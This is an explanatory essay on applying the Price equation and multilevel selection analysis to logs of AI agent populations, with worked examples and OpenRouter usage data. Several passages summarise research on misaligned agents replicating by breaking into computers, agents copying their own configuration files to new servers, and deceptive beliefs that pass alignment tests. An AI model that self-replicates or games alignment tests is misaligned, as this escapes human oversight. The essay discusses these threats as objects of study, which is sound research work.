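# Measuring fitness, inheritance and group membership in logs of AI agent populations

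## What the Price equation needs from a log

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a trait's population average into change due to some members leaving more descendants than others and change due to descendants differing from their ancestors. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to populations with group structure in 1972. Biologists have used the extended version mainly to study cooperation. A cooperative trait can become less common inside every group without becoming less common in the whole population, because groups with many cooperators grow faster. The extended equation measures both the change within groups and the change due to differences in their growth.

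AI agents are language models that run in a loop, with instructions, memory files and tools, until they finish a task. Operators run many of them at once, often in teams, and tend to copy the ones that do well and shut down the ones that don't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens such choices by developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. It compares gradient descent, which trains a single model, to the development of one organism.

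Some training methods deliberately imitate evolution. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes algorithms that divide a population into groups, explicitly modeled on group selection, and others that replace a weak agent with a clone of a strong one between rounds of ordinary training. In these algorithms, the programmer has already defined what counts as success and as a copy. A log of deployed agents contains timestamps, configuration files, token counts and messages, but nobody has marked which of these represent fitness, descent or group membership. The analyst has to choose, and because the Price equation balances for almost any choice, a bad one produces no error.

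### The equation and its symbols

In the form that Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, gives, the equation is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Each member of the starting population has a trait score z and a fitness w, the number of descendants it has at a later count. Mean fitness is w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the mean trait between the two counts. Δz, without the bar, is the average trait of one member's descendants minus that member's own trait. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when members with high scores tend to leave more descendants. E means "average over the starting members", so E(w Δz) is the average of each member's Δz multiplied by its fitness. The change in the mean trait, Δz̄, is the sum of the selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, and the transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄.

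The mean trait at the later count is the total trait of all descendants divided by the number of descendants, or E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Multiplying this mean by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ gives w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz). Since E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z, this is the Price equation, w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The derivation assumes nothing about genes or how agents behave. Critics have therefore called the equation vacuous. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's stock answer that the team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner (2020) replies in *Price's equation made clear* that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. On this view, the equation predicts nothing but is useful because it defines selection for any population. Whether anyone can estimate its terms from data is a separate dispute.

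### Eight agents in two teams

In an invented log, eight agents are running in two teams of four at the first census, a count of the population's members by a stated rule. The trait is sharing, with z = 1 for an agent that posts its findings where teammates can read them and z = 0 for one that does not. Okasha (2004) points out in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* that the mean of a yes-or-no trait scored this way is the proportion of the population that has it. A month later the operator counts the running copies.

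| Team | Agents at the first census | z | Copies per agent next month (w) | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 sharers | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| A | 1 non-sharer | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 sharer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 non-sharers | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Eight agents have become twenty, so mean fitness is 2.5. Four of the original eight were sharers and ten of the twenty are, so the sharing rate stays at 0.5. The average of wz is (3 + 3 + 3 + 1)/8 = 1.25, and w̄z̄ is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the covariance is zero. Copying is faithful, so every Δz is zero and the transmission term is too. The equation for this population is therefore 0 = 0 + 0, even though each non-sharer left one more copy than each sharer in its team.

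The transmission term becomes nonzero if copying goes wrong. Suppose that one copy of each of team A's three sharers starts up without the habit, perhaps because a line is missing from its instructions. Each of those sharers then has three descendants with an average trait of 2/3, so its Δz is −1/3 and its wΔz is −1. The average over eight agents is −0.375, and dividing by 2.5 gives a transmission term of −0.15. The sharing rate falls to 7/20, or 0.35, but the selection term stays at zero because the three copies without the habit still count as descendants of sharers. Mann (2025) stresses this rule in *The Price Equation Since Price*, with the example of a child who grows to 170 cm but is still counted under its 160 cm parent. An analyst who only counted sharers and non-sharers at each census would have mistaken the copying failure for selection against sharing.

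The equation is also closely tied to the textbook conditions for evolution by natural selection, which Richard Lewontin stated in 1970: members differ in a trait, those differences are associated with differences in survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) describes the Price equation as those conditions in mathematical form. Price rewrote the covariance as β × Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the trait and β is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against trait. If members do not vary, Var(z) is zero. If the trait has no association with fitness, β is zero. If descendants drew their trait at random from the old population, the transmission term would, on average, exactly cancel the selection term. As Gardner explains, β × Var(z)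 equals the covariance however badly the line fits, so the equation does not assume that fitness is linear in the trait.

A covariance between a trait and fitness doesn't show that the trait affects fitness. Shelton and Michod give the example of an animal population in which coloration affects fitness and weight is correlated with coloration, so weight covaries with fitness without affecting it. In a log, the same could be true of sharing if most sharers ran on a newer model than the non-sharers and the newer model raised fitness.

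In the eight-agent log, the trait varies and copying is faithful. The trait is associated with fitness within each team but not in the population as a whole, which is the situation Price's 1972 extension handles.

### Splitting the selection term by team

Write Z for a team's average trait and W for its average fitness. Then

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each team]

This is the law of total covariance. Cov(W, Z), divided by w̄, is the between-group term, which is positive when teams with a high average trait tend to have high average fitness. The average of the within-team covariances, divided by w̄, is the within-group term. If teams differ in size, each team's weight in both terms is proportional to its number of members.

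Team A has Z = 0.75 and W = 13/4 = 3.25. Team B has Z = 0.25 and W = 7/4 = 1.75. The covariance across the teams is 0.1875, so the between-group term is 0.1875/2.5 = +0.075. Inside team A the covariance of copies with sharing is 2.25 − 3.25 × 0.75 = −0.1875, and inside team B it is 0.25 − 1.75 × 0.25, again −0.1875. The within-group term is therefore −0.075. (All these covariances divide by the number of members. Many statistics packages divide by one fewer, and then the terms no longer add up.)

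The sharing rate stayed flat because two effects cancelled out: the team with more sharers grew faster, but within each team the non-sharers grew faster. Researchers look for this pattern when they suspect that altruism survives through group structure. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (2022) reports simulated colonies in which selection within colonies appeared to disfavor altruists, and argues that selection among colonies would have to be positive to compensate.

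### Contextual analysis, the rival method

The between-group term can be positive, as it is here at +0.075, even if teams have no effect on sharing. Okasha illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose that an organism's fitness rises with its own height and depends on nothing else. Groups with many tall members will still have a higher average fitness than groups with few, so the between-group term will be positive even though no organism's fitness depends on which group it is in. Shelton and Michod call such collections pseudo-groups.

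Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed a remedy, contextual analysis, which they took from the social sciences. It is a regression of each individual's fitness on its own trait and on a group variable, usually the average trait of its group:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + error

β₁ is the difference in fitness that goes with the individual's own trait when the group average is fixed, and β₂ the difference that goes with the group average when the individual's own trait is fixed. With faithful copying, w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z). In Sober's example β₂ is zero, and the group component disappears.

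The regression w = 1 − z + 4Z fits the eight agents perfectly. A sharer in team A, for instance, gets 1 − 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 3 copies. Var(z) is 0.25 and Var(Z) is 0.0625, so the individual component is −1 × 0.25/2.5 = −0.1 and the group component is 4 × 0.0625/2.5 = +0.1.

Both methods multiply Var(Z) by a slope of fitness on the team average, but they use different slopes. The Price split uses the slope of fitness against Z alone, which is 3, since team A's average is half a unit higher and its agents leave 1.5 more copies each. Contextual analysis uses the slope with the agent's own trait fixed, which is 4. The difference of −1 is β₁. Team A has more sharers, so this effect reduces the fitness of more of its members and lowers the team's average. Price's between-group term includes this reduction, while contextual analysis assigns it to the individual. The reduction contributes −1 × 0.0625/2.5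 = −0.025, which is the whole difference between 0.1 for contextual analysis and 0.075 for the Price split.

The choice matters more in some populations than in others. The table below adds two variants of the log, both with faithful copying and a mean fitness of 2.5. In one, teams make no difference, and every sharer leaves three copies and every non-sharer leaves two. In the other, each team has computing power for ten copies, which its members divide unequally.

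| | Baseline | Teams irrelevant | Ten copies per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per sharer / non-sharer, team A | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 4 |
| Copies per sharer / non-sharer, team B | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| Price: between-group | +0.075 | +0.025 | 0 |
| Price: within-group | −0.075 | +0.075 | −0.15 |
| Contextual: group | +0.1 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Contextual: individual | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Change in sharing rate | 0 | +0.1 | −0.15 |

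The middle column is a problem for Price's split, which finds a group component where team membership has no effect. Contextual analysis has trouble with the right-hand column, where all groups have the same output, an arrangement biologists call soft selection. The regression still finds a group component there because an agent of either type leaves more copies in team A than in team B. Okasha works through a larger example, with fifty organisms in five groups of ten, in which the frequency of small organisms drops by 0.21. Price's method attributes the whole change to selection within groups, while contextual analysis attributes −0.35 to individuals and +0.14 to groups.

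Okasha prefers contextual analysis on balance, though with some doubts. Okasha (2004), in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, compares three such methods and finds none "wholly satisfactory". Bourrat argues that Price's split and contextual analysis both give the wrong causal picture under soft selection. Gardner objects that contextual analysis still treats the individual as the thing selected, so whatever it measures is not group selection in the traditional sense. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since one camp uses "group selection" for differences in the output of groups and the other for the effect of a group on its members. Price's split suits an operator who wants to know which teams the growth came from, while β₂ is closer to measuring what would happen to an agent's copies in a different team.

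Contextual analysis still has a flaw, which Bourrat points out: the team average Z includes the agent itself. He describes an alternative, the neighbour approach, which replaces Z with X, the average of the other members. In the baseline log the fit is again perfect, with w = 1 + 3X. Each agent leaves one copy, plus one for every teammate that shares, and its own sharing has no effect. The −1 in the contextual regression arises because, at a given team average, a sharer has one fewer sharing teammate than a non-sharer. In the neighbour approach both components are zero, because an agent's own sharing has no effect on its fitness and sharers and non-sharers both have 1.5 sharing teammates on average.

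The same twenty copies thus yield ±0.075, ±0.1 or a pair of zeros, and the algebra is correct each time. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews 94 studies of group and multilevel selection and makes the general point that the terms of a partition do not by themselves show the level at which selection acts. The level depends on the process that produced the numbers, such as who reads whose findings and who decides how many copies to launch.

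Field biologists who want causal conclusions often choose contextual analysis. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, uses it because a covariance between groups may be a by-product of selection on individuals. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (2025) applies it to 19 years of records on wild social groups, using measures of each group's social network as group variables instead of averages of members' traits. When a group variable is not an average, Cov(z, Z) replaces Var(Z) in the formula. Contextual analysis cannot separate the effects of z and Z if all agents within each team have the same trait, because z and Z are then equal for every agent. Shelton and Michod encountered this problem with colonies of identical algal cells, and it would also arise with teams of agents that all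 run from one configuration file.

### How traits change and how groups multiply

Everything so far concerns how a trait spreads among agents that work in teams. A separate question is how the teams themselves multiply. Biologists call these multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2, after a 1988 paper by Damuth and Heisler. In multilevel selection 1, a group's fitness is the number of new individuals it produces, in total or per member. In multilevel selection 2, it is the number of new groups it produces.

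Counting individuals and counting groups can rank the same groups differently. Gardner's *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) repeats an example of Okasha's in which two groups each produce twelve daughters, one in four groups of three and the other in three groups of four. They tie on individuals, but the first produces more groups. In the eight-agent log, suppose the operator runs team A's thirteen copies as one team and splits team B's seven into a team of four and a team of three. Team A is then ahead by thirteen agents to seven, but behind by one team to two.

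Researchers disagree about whether the difference between counting by individuals and counting by groups is real or only a matter of bookkeeping. Gardner proposes measuring any unit's success by its expected long-term contribution to future generations, which makes the two counts always agree. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, also treats the distinction as one of perspective, because a group consists of its members and cannot prosper for long independently of them. He allows an exception where groups can grow without limit, though he finds this implausible for most organisms. For example, suppose one kind of group always leaves two daughter groups, each three times its parent's size, and another always leaves three, each twice its parent's size. Both kinds multiply their members sixfold each generation, but the number of groups grows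 faster in the second kind indefinitely.

A month of logs is too short to show the long run, so the distinction between multilevel selection 1 and 2 matters in practice. Okasha notes that Price's two-level split and contextual analysis apply only to multilevel selection 1. To study how teams multiply, an analyst needs a record of which team gave rise to which, and can then apply the single-level Price equation, treating each team as a member of the population.

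### The inputs

To apply the Price equation to agents in teams, an analyst needs five things from the log: a trait score, a fitness value, links from ancestors to descendants, group labels and a census.

The trait score has to come from the same measurement at both counts. If the classifier that detects sharing changes between the counts, the resulting shift in scores is included in Δz and looks like unfaithful copying.

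Fitness has to be a growth factor in the units of the later census. Gardner insists that a trait's covariance with another quantity represents selection only if that quantity measures how much a member's share of the population grew or shrank. A benchmark score or a user rating does not qualify on its own, however closely it tracks success. Agents that no longer exist at the later census stay in the calculation with w = 0. An agent that is still running counts as its own descendant, as does an apple that reaches the basket in Mann's example of a shopper at a grocer's.

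The log must link each descendant to an ancestor, and to only one in the basic equation. New agents with no ancestor in the first census don't count toward any ancestor's fitness, and Mann shows that their contribution falls into the transmission term. A large transmission term can therefore mean that copies drifted from their originals or that someone installed new agents.

Each agent needs exactly one team label at the first census. Its copies count toward that team, wherever they run later. Okasha remarks that the formulas would work just as well if the investigator had drawn the groups arbitrarily, so the results can look sound even when the grouping is poor.

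The census comes before all of these because it determines what counts as a member. In the eight-agent log, each running copy is a member. If each distinct configuration were a member instead, the second census would contain the same eight members as the first, each with a fitness of exactly 1, and there would be no selection to divide.

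## Deciding what counts as one member of the population

One month of activity can contain many members or only one, depending on what the analyst counts. Suppose that all eight agents in the invented log run on the same weights, the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts. Counting weight files gives one member at each date, so selection has no alternatives to act on, while counting running copies gives eight members and later twenty. The table lists five things that could count as a member and the log entries that would mark the birth, copying and death of each. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

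| Member | Birth | Copying | Death | Traits it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | First save of a new checkpoint | Training run that starts from an older checkpoint | Deletion or withdrawal from service | Behaviour under a fixed prompt |
| Running instance | First successful start | Launch from another instance's files | Shutdown, spent budget or lost access | Anything it does often enough to measure |
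| Agent configuration | First use of a new combination of weights, instructions, memory and tools | Launch with the same combination or an edited one | Shutdown of the last instance that uses it | Habits that come from its instructions, memory or tools, or from its weights |
| Single output | Timestamp of the response | Reuse of the text in a prompt, file or training set | Deletion | Features of the text, such as length |
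| Quantum of compute | Increase in a model's allocation | Continued growth of that allocation | Cut in the allocation | The policy of the model that runs on it |

Counting each output as a member matters mainly when developers select outputs to train the next model on. Recent papers on AI populations use the other candidates and differ on which is best.

### Sets of weights

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, counts each trained model as one member of the population. A model's offspring are the successors that developers make by fine-tuning it, distilling it (training a new model on its outputs) or retraining it with a changed design. Updates within a single training run count as development, so a log of training steps does not record generations.

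The trait in this theory is a model's encoding, meaning which situations it tells apart. Dalla Riva requires the encoding to stay frozen while the model is in use, and proves that prompting does not break this condition. A model with fixed weights is a single function from text to probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. If that function gives identical outputs for two situations under every possible prompt, no prompt can make the model distinguish them. The condition can fail if operators load extra weights for particular tasks, because the function then changes from task to task. The ability to distinguish situations is therefore a trait of the model's weights. Sharing findings is a poor candidate for such a trait if one line of instructions can switch it on or off.

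The theory also assumes that the mix of tasks stays roughly stable and that a model's fitness depends on its own performance, not on how common its rivals are. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets". In a commercial market, the tasks or the developers' aims may change before a generation is over. Microgpt is a tiny language model, which Dalla Riva trained on translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The experiment picked parents at random, giving better-performing models a higher chance, and 96% of the changes in average error fell inside the 95% band predicted for this kind of selection.

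*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) also counts models but defines each one as a set of beliefs. Each belief has two numbers, one for its effect on an alignment test and one for its real value to the world. Models with better test scores have more offspring, which are exact copies or, in some versions, copies with a few beliefs swapped. The trait studied is the share of deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm. In runs without swapping, when a tenth of the starting pool came from a deceptive cluster, the final share averaged about 32%.

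An analyst can list every model's beliefs in a simulation, but would have to infer a real model's beliefs from its answers to questions. The analyst could also count each belief, rather than each model, as a member of the population, and treat models as the groups in a two-level Price equation. Because every model in the simulation holds the same number of beliefs, the average share of deceptive beliefs per model equals the share of deceptive beliefs in the whole population.

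Developers can also copy a weight file without changing it. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces only this way cannot evolve, because exact copying creates no new variation. However, the Price equation doesn't need new variation over a single interval, because selection can act on differences already present in the first census.

### Running instances

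A running instance is one active copy of an agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses this unit in a theory of how misaligned agents might multiply by breaking into computers. It counts active systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. Moving or restarting a system doesn't add a member, and copying its weights adds one only if another active system results. A controller and its subagents, the helpers it starts for parts of a task, count as one member if they act as one system. Without that rule, an agent that started five helpers just before the second census would appear to have left six descendants, itself and the five helpers.

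Crawley and Tanaka count a new system as a member of the population once it can help add further systems. Where an operator launches all the agents, an analyst needs a different threshold, such as completing startup and accepting a task. Hintze's experiments show why a threshold is needed. A small language model wrote out a 1,791-byte program that trained a new model to write out the same program. In each of three generations, Hintze sampled twenty offspring programs, of which fourteen or fifteen were exact copies and the rest contained fatal errors. Hintze counts only offspring that can reproduce, so each parent had fourteen or fifteen offspring, not twenty. In an agent log, if copies of sharers crashed at startup more often than copies of non-sharers, a count of launches would miss the sharers' disadvantage.

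Crawley and Tanaka also count existing systems that the population recruits. Including them works for a head count, but the Price equation compares descendants with ancestors, and a recruit did not get its traits from its recruiter. An analyst should treat the recruit as a newcomer without an ancestor.

### Configurations and the files that define them

Counting each distinct configuration only once hides selection, so an analyst who uses configurations as the unit has to weight each one by its number of running copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) writes the Price equation in this form, with types and their frequencies in place of individuals. In the eight-agent table, Team A's three identical sharers are one row with a weight of 3/8 and a growth factor of 3, and the equation's terms are the same as for eight separate agents.

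*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a blog post about agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, proposes a smaller unit. Text files of about 50 kilobytes define an individual OpenClaw agent. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and communication style. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Anyone can download the rest of the framework, and the language model can stay on its provider's computers. To replicate, an agent only has to find a server, install the framework, copy its files and start the program. It doesn't need to copy the model's weights, which are more than a million times larger than those files.

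Under this proposal, the files are the replicator, whichever model runs them. A mutation is any edit to them, even a line the agent appends to its own history. Lineages can combine as well as split, which is a problem for the basic Price equation because it allows each descendant only one ancestor. The post describes a threat its author expects, not an observed population. It credits the idea to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute.

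An analyst can test whether the files carry a particular trait, such as sharing, by running the same files on two models and two sets of files on the same model. The files are a reasonable unit for studying sharing if it depends on them and hardly at all on the model, but not if it depends mainly on the model.

The choice has a large effect when an operator upgrades a model. Suppose the operator moves team B to a new model between the censuses but keeps its files, and its agents behave as before. An analyst who counts files gets a selection term of zero, the same as without the upgrade. An analyst who treats each new pairing of weights and files as a member without an ancestor gives all four of team B's original agents a fitness of zero. Only team A's nine sharers and four non-sharers then count as descendants, so the selection term is 9/13 − 1/2, or +0.19. This would look like selection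 for sharing, even though the upgrade changed no agent's behaviour. Team B's seven agents bring the sharing rate back to 0.5, which adds −0.19 to the transmission term.

### Quanta of compute

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines one member as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several members. Members with the same heritable policy, such as those in one model family, form a lineage. The policy is the probability that a member provides a service to humans instead of putting all its resources into its own replication.

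This unit makes models of very different sizes comparable, but it can change the answer. Suppose each of the original eight agents uses one quantum. At the second census, each copy of a sharer uses two, because writing up findings for more teammates takes more processing, and every other copy still uses one. The twenty copies then count as thirty members, twenty of which belong to sharers. The sharing rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the whole change of +0.17 is selection, whereas counting running copies gives a selection term of zero. Both figures are correct, because sharers took over more of the operator's hardware without becoming a larger proportion of its agents.

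Harris instead treats a program as the member and defines its fitness as the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. An analyst must therefore decide whether to count compute itself or use it to measure the success of something else, because doing both would count the same growth twice.

### Setting the interval between censuses

In Harris's model, each program can arise in only one generation, so ancestors and descendants never run at the same time. A deployed agent that starts in March, however, may still be running in April, together with its copies and their copies. Its fitness over the month is the number of those descendants running at the second census, plus one if the agent itself is still running.

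Crawley and Tanaka's model uses the same accounting for a whole population. During one interval, each member tries to add others and succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ members on average, and a fraction μ of existing members disappears. Mean fitness over the interval is then about 1 + κq − μ. If κ is 2, q is 0.1 and μ is 0.05, mean fitness is 1.15 over one interval and 1.15⁴, or about 1.75, over four. Both numbers describe the same growth, so a fitness value is meaningful only if its interval is stated.

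The interval between censuses also affects how much of the change counts as selection. Suppose a population starts with one agent that shares. In the first week, the operator makes one copy of it, which loses the habit. By the end of the month, the line that still shares has one running member and the line that doesn't has three, so the sharing rate has fallen from 1 to 0.25. With censuses only at the start and end of the month, the whole change of −0.75 counts as transmission, because a population of one has no variation for selection to act on. An extra census after the first week splits the change into −0.5 from transmission, when the copy lost the habit, and −0.25 from selection, when the non-sharing line grew faster.

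An interval should therefore be short enough that few members have grandchildren before the second census, but long enough for new copies to start up and show the trait. If lifespans vary too much for one interval to meet both conditions, the analyst can take frequent censuses and apply the equation to each interval separately. The right length depends on the unit. Lo and Zhao set a generation at one cycle of training and deployment, roughly three months to a year, which would be far too long for instances that an operator replaces every day. For weights, the interval must also be short enough to meet Dalla Riva's condition that the mix of tasks stays roughly stable.

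Theoretical predictions can depend on the time unit too. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, humans help AI systems only by restoring them after shared failures. Selection then favours serving humans at most a fraction p/c of the time, where p is the probability of a shared failure in each cycle and c is the fraction of a member's resources that the service uses. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the limit is 20%. Lo and Zhao note that this limit changes with the definition of a generation, because p and c are both measured per cycle.

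### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand observations

Instances with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, and a fault in their shared hardware can stop all of them at once. Lo and Zhao model such shared failures but assume that members choose their actions independently. They call this assumption an approximation when several quanta belong to one deployed copy and act together.

A lineage's chance of survival can depend heavily on whether its members choose independently. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple model in which one of two actions succeeds in each generation. Members that chose it leave m offspring and the others leave none. Suppose m is 4 and each of a thousand members chooses each action with probability 1/2. If they choose independently, about half succeed in each generation and the lineage roughly doubles. If they all make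 the same choice, the lineage either quadruples or dies out. Mean fitness is 2 in both cases, but the second lineage has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten generations, because its thousand members share one random choice per generation.

Suppose a log contains a thousand copies of one sharer and a thousand copies of one non-sharer, and the sharer's copies multiply faster. In the Price equation, the rise in sharing correctly appears as selection. But the log provides closer to two observations than two thousand on whether sharing helps agents multiply, because any other difference between the two originals could have produced the same result. Even if the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of only 0.1, the average over a thousand copies is about as precise as the average over ten independent agents.

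Agents with different weights can also be dependent. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes sharing weights from sharing a context or a reward. In its example, two different models take turns in one conversation and receive a joint reward, so their successes rise and fall together. An analyst has to check what else agents share besides weights, including tasks, memory and operators. Researchers running simulations avoid this problem by repeating the whole history. Eicher ran each setting fifty times with different random seeds and treated the run, not the model, as the independent observation. For deployed agents, the nearest equivalent is a set of separate deployments with different operators and tasks.

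### A test for the chosen unit

Before computing anything, an analyst can test the chosen unit by drawing a few members from each census and checking that it is possible to trace the unit's source, measure a trait at both dates and count the unit's contribution to the second census.

Running instances qualify as members if the launch record names the instance or files from which each copy started. Sets of weights qualify if developers record which checkpoint each training run began with, though a company may have too few sets for an analyst to learn much about selection. Single outputs often don't qualify because they have no recorded parent. Individual units of processing time don't qualify either, because logs don't link one unit to an earlier one, but an analyst can still trace the total compute allocated to each lineage.

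## Deployment share and retained checkpoints as measures of fitness

An operator with complete launch records can count each agent's running copies. Outsiders rarely have such records, but they can often find out how much of a platform's traffic each model handles. Deployment share is therefore a common fitness proxy, meaning a logged quantity used in place of fitness. It is the fraction of a population's activity that belongs to one member or type of member. Another common proxy is survival, meaning whether a model is still in service, or whether its weights still exist, at the second census.

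### Relative fitness as a ratio of shares

Suppose a type makes up n of the N members at the first census, and its descendants make up n′ of the N′ members at the second. Its fitness is w = n′/n, and mean fitness is w̄ = N′/N. Dividing one by the other gives

w/w̄ = (n′/N′) / (n/N)

The right-hand side is the type's share at the second census divided by its share at the first. Gardner's *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* defines relative fitness in the same way, as a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. The selection term requires no other measure of fitness, because Cov(w, z)/w̄ equals Cov(w/w̄, z). An analyst can therefore compute it from percentages without knowing how many copies are running.

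In the eight-agent log, team A's three sharers make up 37.5% of the first census, and their copies make up 45% of the second. The second share divided by the first is 1.2, which matches each sharer's three copies divided by the mean of 2.5 copies per agent. Team B's sharer falls from 12.5% to 5%, a ratio of 0.4. Across the whole population, the average of these ratios, weighted by the first shares, should always be 1.

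### New entrants

That average falls below 1 when the second census includes members without ancestors in the first. Suppose the operator also installs five new agents, so that 25 are running. Team A's sharers now have 9 of the 25, or 36%, and their ratio is 0.96. Their share has fallen even though they still left three copies each, more than the average of 2.5. The weighted average of the ratios is 0.8 because a fifth of the agents in the second census are new.

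To correct this, the analyst leaves the entrants out and computes the second shares among the other twenty agents. The entrants' effect on the mean trait then gets a term of its own:

Δz̄ = (1 − e)(selection term + transmission term) + e(z̄ₙ − z̄)

Here e is the fraction of agents in the second census who are entrants, z̄ₙ is the entrants' mean trait and z̄ is the mean trait at the first census. If all five entrants share, the last term is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.1, and the sharing rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 (15/25) without any net selection for sharing.

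The correction matters in real usage data. OpenRouter is a platform that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of language models. It measures traffic in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports a total of 210 trillion tokens for the week ending November 22, 2026, up 8.2% from the week before. It also reports the growth of the leading models, so an analyst can compute their relative fitness.

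| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Weekly growth | Relative fitness, all models | Relative fitness without Hy4 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 65 | +16% | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 15.4 | −1% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.2 | +3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Hy4 flash | 10.2 | New | Undefined | Left out |

GLM-5.3-Flash lost share that week only because a new model arrived. Among the older models, it grew at the average rate. Excluding any other models that launched that week would raise the figures in the last column further.

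More entrants appear over longer intervals. In OpenRouter's rankings for the thirty days to late October 2026, two of the ten most-used models had no traffic in the previous thirty days. Two others, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had grown by more than 999%. Both date from September 22, so the earlier window included only their first few days, which inflated their growth. This can happen because a thirty-day total adds up activity over a period instead of counting members at one moment, as a census does. Comparing one day's traffic with that of the same weekday four weeks later would avoid the problem.

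Some models that appear to be new entrants are probably descendants of older ones. In the same rankings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 41% of its tokens in a week while a newer version, V4.1 Flash 1017, gained 382%. Their combined usage grew 43%, from about 37 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. An analyst who treats the newer version as a descendant of the older one will see a fast-growing lineage, while one who treats them as unrelated will see one model displacing another. Usage data alone cannot show whether one model descends from another. For one heavily used model, Space Bunny Alpha, the rankings list the developer only as "stealth".

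### The OpenRouter study

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. For each request, the platform's records gave them the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the response, and whether the model called a tool, but none of the text.

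Over that year, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, grew to about a third of all tokens. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of a week's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Part of this 25-fold increase in share went to models such as Kimi K2 that came out during the year, so it doesn't measure the relative fitness of any one model. It would be closer to a fitness value if the members of the population were developers and each new release counted as growth of its developer.

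The leading models also changed quickly. Two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model handled more than about a quarter.

*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a week around the start of June 2026. That share covers only models that the data listed by name, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure of one third. Total traffic grew about 29-fold, from 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later, according to Yicai Global. A model that tripled its tokens over that year would have a relative fitness of only about 0.1.

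Aubakirova and colleagues also measured how long users stayed with a model. They grouped users by the month they started using it and counted how many were still active in later months. Most groups shrank fast, but about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in month five. The researchers suggest that these models were the first to handle some task those users needed, and that the users then built their systems around them. Nobody can check this without the text of the requests, since the retention curves could look much the same if switching were merely inconvenient.

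Retention is only part of a model's fitness, even in a census of users. A model that keeps 40% of its users over an interval and gains no others has a fitness of 0.4. A model that keeps 10% and gains two new users for each one it had has a fitness of 2.1. Retention in the study also differs from survival between censuses because it includes people who leave and later come back, so it can rise over time, as it did in several groups of DeepSeek users.

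### What the study leaves out

OpenRouter's data omit usage through developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and private servers. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform "a representative lens", but concede in their limitations section that it gives only a partial view. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, and their conclusion that customers do best with a mix of models is also an argument for using OpenRouter. This is more a reason for caution about their interpretations than about the token counts.

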